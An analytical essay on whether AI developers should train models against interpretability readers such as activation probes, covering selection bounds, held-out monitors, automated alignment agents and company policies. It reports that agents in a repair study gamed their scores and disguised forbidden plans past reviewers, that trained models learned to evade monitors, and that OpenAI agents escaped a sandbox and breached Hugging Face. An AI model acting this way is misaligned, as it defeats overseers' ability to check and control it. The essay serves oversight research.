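Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound for best-of-$n$ sampling, though researchers had often treated it as exact. It overstates the movement when several samples can be identical. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 earns the higher reward. The movement never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit.

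A pass/fail audit applies even less pressure. As OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains, taking the first sample that meets a condition moves the distribution by the negative log of the probability of meeting it. In the example where 78% of candidates pass, that is $-\ln 0.78$, or about 0.25 nats.

A single choice among 16 candidates can make any given kind of model at most 16 times as likely, because each candidate has only the original chance of being that kind. If 1 in 1,000 candidates is misaligned and looks unusually innocent to the reader, the developers will end up with such a model at most 1.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit. In the invented coding example with three kinds of answer, one combination of penalties raised the share of justified cheats from 1% to 82%.

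The difference comes from how often each method uses the reader. A run with 2,000 updates and 32 responses per update uses 64,000 scores, and each update builds on the last. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically moved a model by about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-$n$ sampling would need about 60,000 samples to move it that far.

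These figures don't show that choosing among 16 models is five or six times safer, because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure is for a change in one model's responses, while the 1.8 nats are for the developers' choice of which model to keep. Even when both figures are for responses, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. They found that reinforcement learning moved a model much further than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same gain in score, and also moved it further before over-optimisation began. A small change can substantially alter a model's behaviour if it is well aimed, and a large change may be unrelated to the reward.

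The bound also covers only one choice. If developers keep the best of 16 models, train 16 new versions of the winner, choose again, and repeat this for ten rounds, the bound rises to about 18 nats. Real development is more like this than like drawing ideas at random from a list, because developers use earlier results to decide what to try next. The LessWrong post concedes this but argues that validation still involves a lot of trial and error, and that overfitting to a validation set is in practice a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. That is a reasonable expectation for a few dozen attempts, but less so for many more.

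### When two checkpoints write the same text

Choosing between checkpoints is riskier in one respect than subtracting a probe's score from the reward, because the developer compares two ways of encoding the same text, which a policy-gradient algorithm never does.

Suppose two checkpoints cheat on the macro task equally often and write the same scripts when they do. Their activations differ because of representation drift, so a cheating probe gives one an average score of 0.6 and the other 0.3. If the developer keeps the checkpoint that scored 0.3, this doesn't reduce cheating, but it leaves them with the model whose cheating is harder to detect.

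The size of this effect depends on how much the encodings vary. If 16 checkpoints behave identically but drift gives their average probe scores a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score will be about 0.09 below the mean on average. If the checkpoints also differ in how often they cheat, the lowest score will partly reflect less cheating. When both sources of variation are equal in size and follow a bell curve, half of the apparent improvement is real, by the same formula as for regressional Goodhart.

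Drift can be much larger than in this example. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that drift made general deception probes unreliable even in runs without a probe penalty. A developer who used such a probe to choose between an early and a late checkpoint from one of these runs might well choose the late one, which hardcodes more.

Developers who choose between models can only pick from the differences that drift happens to produce, whereas training that differentiates through the probe would search for such a checkpoint. They can also test for the problem by running every candidate on the same set of texts, some of which contain known cheats. If one candidate gets lower scores on those cheats than the others, its low score on its own responses is weak evidence of good behaviour.

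They could instead run every candidate's responses through one frozen copy of the starting model and read that copy's activations. Differences in how the candidates encode information then can't affect the ranking. But as with the hallucination probes, the frozen copy may not represent an intention that only the trained model has.

### Repairing a cause instead of rewarding a clean reading

Readings can also lead people to a fault in training, as the NLA's descriptions did when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly switched languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the model directly by replacing "vodka" with "champagne" in the prompt it had answered in Russian. The model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" could not have been the only cause.

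They also examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual answer and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA was not mentioning languages at random.

Five transcripts would be weak evidence for a claim about what the model was computing. But the researchers went on to find faulty training examples that paired English prompts with foreign-language responses, and those examples exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are accurate.

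The researchers used the readings only to decide where to look, and anyone can check which language the model answers in after a repair. If developers had instead penalised descriptions that mentioned Russian, the faulty examples would have kept training the model to switch languages. The penalty would have favoured any version of the habit that the NLA did not describe.

Repairing the cause of a behaviour also leaves the reader intact. The faulty data produced both the behaviour and the reading, so removing it should reduce both without changing how the reading depends on the behaviour. In the audit example, such a repair lowers the share of models that are misaligned, rather than raising the share of misaligned models that pass, as a change aimed at the audit would.

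In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an NLA suggests that a model resents being monitored, and developers remove some stories about rebellious robots from its training data. If the descriptions stop mentioning resentment, the developers may have removed the attitude or just the vocabulary the NLA relied on to describe it. The model's answers don't show which happened, whereas in the Russian case the language of the answers settled the question. If the developers then try other changes until the descriptions no longer mention resentment, they are again choosing models by the reading.

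Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* is more optimistic about working this way. It says that one benefit of detecting misalignment is that researchers can study how to prevent or remove it by repeatedly trying fixes against their detectors, or even by training against them, and that this becomes more useful as the detectors become more robust. This seems right for research, especially on models in which researchers have planted the misalignment and can check whether it is gone, but a developer with an unexplained reading from a commercial model usually can't check this.

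### When AI agents run the repairs

People can carry out only a few such repairs on each model, but AI agents can attempt hundreds. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and hallucination, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

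For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, then wrote a program to train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate system scored the trained model and added the result to a shared leaderboard. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all the runs.

None of the scores came from a reading of the model's internals. The agents tried to improve three to five public benchmarks for each failure, which grade what the model outputs. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

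$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The researchers combined these values with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They used other measures for different purposes.

| Measure | Use in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks per failure | The score that the agents tried to raise |
| Tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Ruled out methods that clearly damaged the model's abilities |
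| One further safety benchmark per failure | Hidden from the agents; the researchers used it to choose a method for further tests |
| Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model converses with another to provoke bad behaviour | Final test, which the researchers did not use to choose anything |

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and it also did better in the Petri audits in almost every case. Some hidden benchmarks closely resembled the ones that the agents optimised. For power seeking, for example, Chen and colleagues held out different games from the same benchmark. The Petri results are therefore stronger evidence, since the auditor invented new scenarios. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry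 over to others.

These results suggest that a repair loop can produce real improvements if its target is broad and measures behaviour. They don't show that it would do so with a reader as the target. The agents could propose almost any training method, and for jailbreaks they combined ordinary safety training with edits to the model's internal refusal direction. If their score had come from a probe, an agent could have fitted its own similar probe and added it to the loss. The researchers would only have been choosing between finished models, but each could have been trained against the probe for many gradient updates.

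For the same reason, the best-of-$n$ bound is of little use for a loop like this. The bound for a choice among 150 models would be 4.0 nats, but it assumes that every candidate comes from the same fixed distribution. These agents read the leaderboard and built on the methods that had worked, so earlier scores influenced later candidates. Chen and colleagues also note that the highest of about 150 noisy scores will be somewhat too high.

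The agents' methods also did damage that the researchers' checks were too coarse to catch. For all ten failures, the best method lowered scores on the instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because the test had so few questions that the check could only rule out drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but doesn't certify that they are unchanged. An audit with a reader could miss losses in the same way.

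Some agents tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, as evidence that such agents are prone to cheating. In the new study, a monitor searched each agent's complete record afterwards, and the researchers judged that 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method hoping that noise would raise its score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This is the problem from the audit example, in which a misaligned model with a 10% chance of passing gets through after enough attempts. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

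No cheating attempt became the reported method for any failure, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, a rerun that scored well by chance. But Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation or overfit the hidden benchmark.

Target and test were also no longer separate in the experiment closest to commercial practice, where the Petri score served as both. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

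The researchers also rejected any attempt that made the model more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. These checks probably prevented some bad solutions, but they also became criteria for selecting attempts. The 65% warrants more caution than the earlier Petri results because it is the best of many attempts on the measure the agent was trying to improve. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

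*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that human reviewers will miss the worst errors in such work. Optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. AI reviewers may not make up for this, since models with shared weights and training data tend to make related mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, checked the code and reviewed the records flagged for cheating.

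Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is safer because they use a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgement, to determine whether a repair works. This defence is fairly strong for jailbreaks, where a grader can check whether the model gave harmful help. It would be much weaker if the agents were trying to remove a hidden motive and the only evidence of success were a reader's output.

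Developers who automate repairs would also have to decide who sees that output. Chen and colleagues' agents saw their scores but not the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. The target model may need similar restrictions, because Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* that a monitor's past verdicts can give a model information about what the monitor detects.

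## Which signals should be kept out of training, and how?

A reader that has influenced a model's training, even through a few rounds of repairs, is a weaker check on that model. Developers with several readers therefore need a rule for which ones may affect training. Most people who have written about this favour one of three rules: keep every reading of a model's internals out of training, train on some readers and reserve others for checking, or decide property by property, based on how hard each property is to disguise.

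### Three rules and the case for each

Mowshowitz gives the strictest rule, that developers train only on a model's final output. This avoids the risk that a model learns to evade the reader, and people can check whether a company obeys it. An engineer can read the training code to see whether a probe's score enters the reward, but it takes experiments to tell whether one probe is independent enough of another to serve as a check, and the answer may change during training. OpenAI and Anthropic both exposed their models' written reasoning to graders by mistake, and a rule with exceptions would leave room for more such mistakes.

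A ban also works even if no one knows what the readers miss. Goodfire's intentional design seems to split each training update into parts that researchers can interpret, then apply only the parts they want. One critic replied that this would help only if researchers could interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the training pressure would go into the parts they don't understand.

Supporters of a ban can still act on readings after training. One suggestion on LessWrong is to build a separate AI that edits the target model's reasoning or activations until they look aligned, and to switch it on only outside training so that the target model can't adapt to it. The hope is that editing the model's thoughts will make it lose a plan it never learned to hide. But the editor might change only how the plan looks, which would remove the evidence a monitor needs. The monitor would have to read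 the activations before the edit.

Under a ban, developers give up whatever improvement a reader could bring. The reader may still stop working, because activations also drift in ordinary training.

The case for keeping only some readers out of training starts from the fact that developers can't measure alignment directly, so all alignment training optimises a stand-in for it. Human approval of a final answer is one stand-in and a probe's score is another, so allowing the first and forbidding the second is somewhat arbitrary. The serious harm comes when developers have trained on every measure they trust and have none left to check the result.

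Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, sets a red line for developers. They should keep some measure of alignment that they never train on, and they should not train on anything remotely similar to it. The second requirement is harder to meet. For example, a developer could train on a deception probe at one layer and reserve a probe fitted to the same examples at the next layer. One probe would technically stay out of training, but the two are so similar that this would probably cross Kokotajlo's line.

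Reserving only some readers for testing also lets developers use the others to train for aligned reasoning. A held-out test can show whether a model's reasoning is aligned, but it doesn't change how the model reasons. If developers never train on any signal close to aligned reasoning, they may not get it in the high-stakes situations where they need it.

Goodfire's work on hallucination comes closest to the third rule, deciding case by case, because a model can admit ignorance more easily than it can learn to evade a probe. The experiments support treating properties differently, since results have ranged from no cheating to cheating in most runs. But developers must judge in advance how hard a property is to disguise. They can learn this for false claims by running experiments, though they usually have no labelled cases of hidden motives to experiment on.

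These last two rules work together, since one helps developers choose what to train on and the other gives them a way to check the result. Taken together, the experiments suggest four conditions for training on an internal reading:

1. The model can already produce honest responses that earn a good reward.
2. The training algorithm uses the reader's score only as a number and never differentiates through the reader. Reading a frozen copy of the model gives further protection against drift.
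3. The penalty for a bad reading and the KL penalty are large enough that honesty is the model's best option.
4. Developers keep other readers out of training and have evidence that these still work afterwards.

Most of the failures described so far violated at least one of the first three conditions. For example, Libon and colleagues differentiated through their fixed probe, and in Wong and colleagues' coding runs with a general probe, cheating was rewarded more than honesty from the start. The fourth condition is the least tested.

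### What makes a held-out monitor informative

A reserved reader is useful only if it catches cheats that the training signal misses. In an invented example, probes A and B each catch 800 of 1,000 known cheats, and developers plan to train on A and reserve B. The two probes overlap as follows.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 750 | 50 |
| A misses | 50 | 150 |

Suppose training on A removes all the cheats that A catches and leaves the other 200 in their original proportions. B catches 50 of those 200, so its detection rate has fallen from 80% to 25%, although neither the probe nor the model's encoding of cheating has changed. If the errors of A and B had been independent, B would have caught 160 of the 200, still 80%.

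Agreement between readers can therefore mislead developers. The probes in the table agree on 90% of the cheats, while two equally accurate probes with independent errors would agree on only 68%. A developer who picked the reserve probe that best matched the training probe would get a poor check. The share of A's misses that B catches is the figure to check before training.

This share also affects how developers should interpret a low score after training. If a reader catches a share $d$ of cheats and wrongly flags a share $a$ of honest responses, and it flags a share $f$ of all responses, then the true rate of cheating is

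$$c = \frac{f - a}{d - a}$$

Suppose B flags 5% of the trained model's responses, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. If B still catches 80% of cheats, the model cheats in about 4% of its responses. If B now catches only 25%, the model cheats in about 13%. B flags 5% of responses in both cases, so developers can't tell which case they are in without measuring $d$ again after training.

Two readers can also begin with different errors and then fail together. Suppose that A and B read the same layer and compute $w_A \cdot h$ and $w_B \cdot h$, with $w_A$ and $w_B$ of equal length, and that training shifts the activation on a cheat by $-\eta w_A$, directly against probe A. The two scores then change by

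$$\Delta_A = -\eta \|w_A\|^2, \qquad \Delta_B = -\eta\, w_A \cdot w_B = \Delta_A \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. If $\cos\theta$ is 0.6, B loses 60% as much as A. If the directions are at right angles, B loses nothing. But training changes a network's weights, and the resulting shift in activations is rarely this tidy. A wide angle is a good sign when choosing a reserve, but developers still have to train a model to see which readers degrade together.

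Few experiments have tested whether readers kept out of training stay accurate, and their results are mixed. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the scores of the probe used in training fell, while probes at later layers showed no similar fall. But training against one language-model judge also made three others much less accurate. McGuinness and colleagues (December 2025) found that a model trained to evade some monitors can also evade others that weren't used in its training. So developers can't assume that a reader is a reliable backup just because they kept it out of the reward.

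Fitting a reserve to different examples, reading a different layer or using a different kind of reader should make its errors more independent. But readers that rely on the same assistant model may still share its mistakes. For example, if Claude writes the examples for a deception probe and also judges the descriptions from an NLA, both readers may be wrong in the same way about what counts as deception. When a check that uses no reader is available, such as opening the file to look for macros, it avoids this problem.

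### Testing a reserve on known cases

Researchers could test reserved readers, meaning those kept out of training, on something like the macro task, where anyone can tell a cheat from an honest solution. Before training, they would fit all the readers, then choose and record a threshold for each. They would use one probe in the reward. The reserved readers might be a probe at a later layer fitted to other examples, an activation oracle with a fixed question, and a monitor that reads the text.

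They would then train several models with the penalty and several without it. They would need the models without it because drift in a model's internals can make a reader less accurate even if nobody trains against that reader. They would need several of each because runs on such tasks tend to end with either almost no cheating or a great deal.

Afterwards, they would test every reader on labelled examples of cheating from before and after training. For a reader of activations, they can run each set of examples through both the starting model and the trained model. The invented detection rates below are for one reserved probe.

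| | Starting model's activations | Trained model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats written before training | 80% | 74% |
| Cheats written after training | 45% | 40% |

The first column compares two sets of text in the same model, so the fall from 80% to 45% is due entirely to the change in text. The top row compares two models on the same text, so the smaller fall from 80% to 74% is due to the change in activations. Realigning this probe with the trained model's activations would therefore recover little. The developers would do better to find a reader that responds to different features of the text.

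The runs without a penalty help explain the smaller fall. If the probe also drops to about 74% on the old cheats in those runs, ordinary drift is enough to explain the fall. If the probe stays at 80%, the penalty is probably responsible, directly or indirectly.

Researchers should record both the AUC and the detection rate at the original threshold. If training lowers every response's score by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change, because cheats still rank above honest responses as often as before. But fewer cheats reach the threshold, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would miss the loss. The detection rate can also stay high because the reader has begun to flag nearly everything, so researchers need to measure false alarms on honest responses too.

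Measuring a reader's detection rate precisely requires many cheats. If a reader catches 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 out of 200, the interval runs from about 74% to 85%. The better training works, the fewer cheats the model produces and the harder it is to collect 200. Researchers could ask the trained model to cheat, but cheats written on request may be much more conspicuous than those that survived the penalty, in which case testing on them would overstate how well the reserve reader works.

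A reader is also no longer held in reserve if developers see a bad result from it, change the recipe and test again, because they have started using it to select models. They could instead tune the recipe on similar tasks where the right answers are known, and wait until the end to use the reserved readers on the real task. How well this works depends on how similar the tasks are. For a hidden motive, the nearest substitute is probably a model in which researchers have planted one, and nobody knows how closely a planted motive resembles one that arises by itself.

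A model can learn from a monitor's past verdicts, so the reserve's verdicts should also stay out of the target model's prompts and training data.

### Are probes safer to train on than written reasoning?

Researchers who would allow some training on probes often still oppose training on the chain of thought, because they can fit new probes afterwards and because people never read activations directly. Probes are also easier to hold back from training, since researchers can set aside some that were fitted on other layers or other data. The contrast between Wong and colleagues' later-layer probes and their language-model judges gives this some support.

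But a penalty from a probe also changes what the model writes. Defenders of probes reply that the resulting evasions have so far been easy to spot. For example, a person reading a whole response would probably notice the excuses and confessions that *The Obfuscation Atlas* describes.

This reply assumes that the written reasoning stays informative, but there is evidence that it is becoming less so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, thinks this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

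An internal reader is more valuable when the text monitor is weaker. Suppose a text monitor catches 80% of cheats and an internal reader catches 60%, with independent errors. The text monitor alone misses 20% and the two together miss 8%, so the internal reader reduces missed cheats by 12 percentage points. If the text monitor catches only 40%, it misses 60% alone and the two together miss 24%, so the same internal reader reduces missed cheats by 36 points. Losing it through training would then add three times as many missed cheats as when the text monitor caught 80%.

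People also increasingly rely on activations, though they read them through probes and NLAs rather than as raw numbers. According to Lindsey, investigations of Anthropic's recent security incidents often depended on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A worrying reading might be the first sign of such a problem, or in some cases the only sign.

The ability to fit new probes also helps more with some properties than with others. A developer could replace a damaged hallucination probe within days, because a search engine can supply new labels, but there may be no labelled examples for fitting a new probe to detect an unspoken motive. The case for using probes rather than written reasoning as a training signal is therefore fairly good when the behaviour can be checked in some other way, and poor when the activations contain the only evidence. The latter situation is likely to become more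 common if models write down less of their reasoning.

Training on probes looks acceptable because people can still read the model's text, and less readable text looks acceptable because researchers can still read the activations. A developer who relied on both of these arguments could lose both sources of evidence.

### What developers say they do

Most of what developers have said in public concerns written reasoning. Crouse (2025) reports in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a joint position paper in July 2025. They warned that the ability to monitor chains of thought may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The recommendation is much weaker than a ban, and the researchers were not making commitments for their companies.

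OpenAI has a more definite policy. It found that graders had seen chains of thought by accident. It then said that it still aims to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and that it is improving its processes to prevent further accidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates how well monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. If OpenAI changed its training in response to these evaluations, it would be selecting for readable models. That is safer than selecting for models that look innocent, because a model that openly plans to cheat does well on a test of readability.

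There is much less information about internals. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI uses them for monitoring. Activation probes first pick out patterns in a model's internal activity. AI reviewers then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can investigate the full transcript to decide whether a person should intervene. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex, its programming tool.

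OpenAI tested the system on records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

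These figures show why OpenAI has a lot to lose if the probes stop working, though they describe the whole system and don't isolate the probes' contribution. OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure that a model is aligned. Training is also when developers would be tempted to turn a probe's score into a penalty.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule on whether responses flagged by a probe may also be given less reward or left out of the training data. Even if not, an alert can influence the model through the people who respond to it. If they stop a run and repair the environment, they remove a cause of the behaviour, but if they keep returning to an earlier checkpoint and resuming training until the alerts stop, they are using the probes to select a model.

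Anthropic's position on internals is also incomplete. Lindsey describes a shift from trying to understand networks completely, a long-term goal, to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Both use readings outside the reward. The system card for Mythos Preview likewise describes NLAs as tools for auditing a model. But Anthropic does not appear to have ruled out training on internal readings, and its accidental exposure of written reasoning shows that graders can see signals a company didn't intend them to see.

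Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. Nanda and Josh Engels, who co-wrote it, also worked with Wong on the experiments that added probe penalties to the reward of a small Qwen model, and Nanda defends research on this practice. Their work doesn't show how Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models, and the company does not appear to have published a rule about using their internals.

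Outside assessors could in principle fill some of these gaps. They could also hold a reserved reader themselves, so that a developer could not tune a model against it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert safeguards and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. It will have access to checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that OpenAI's own monitors missed.

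Goodfire will analyse model internals during training runs. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements, so its readings are likely to affect how OpenAI trains its models. If OpenAI wanted a reader that played no part in development, it would have to reserve a different one.

The agreements give assessors less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo may be able to tell from the training records whether a probe's score was used in the reward in the runs it examines. For other runs, and for other companies, outsiders would have to rely on what the developer tells them.
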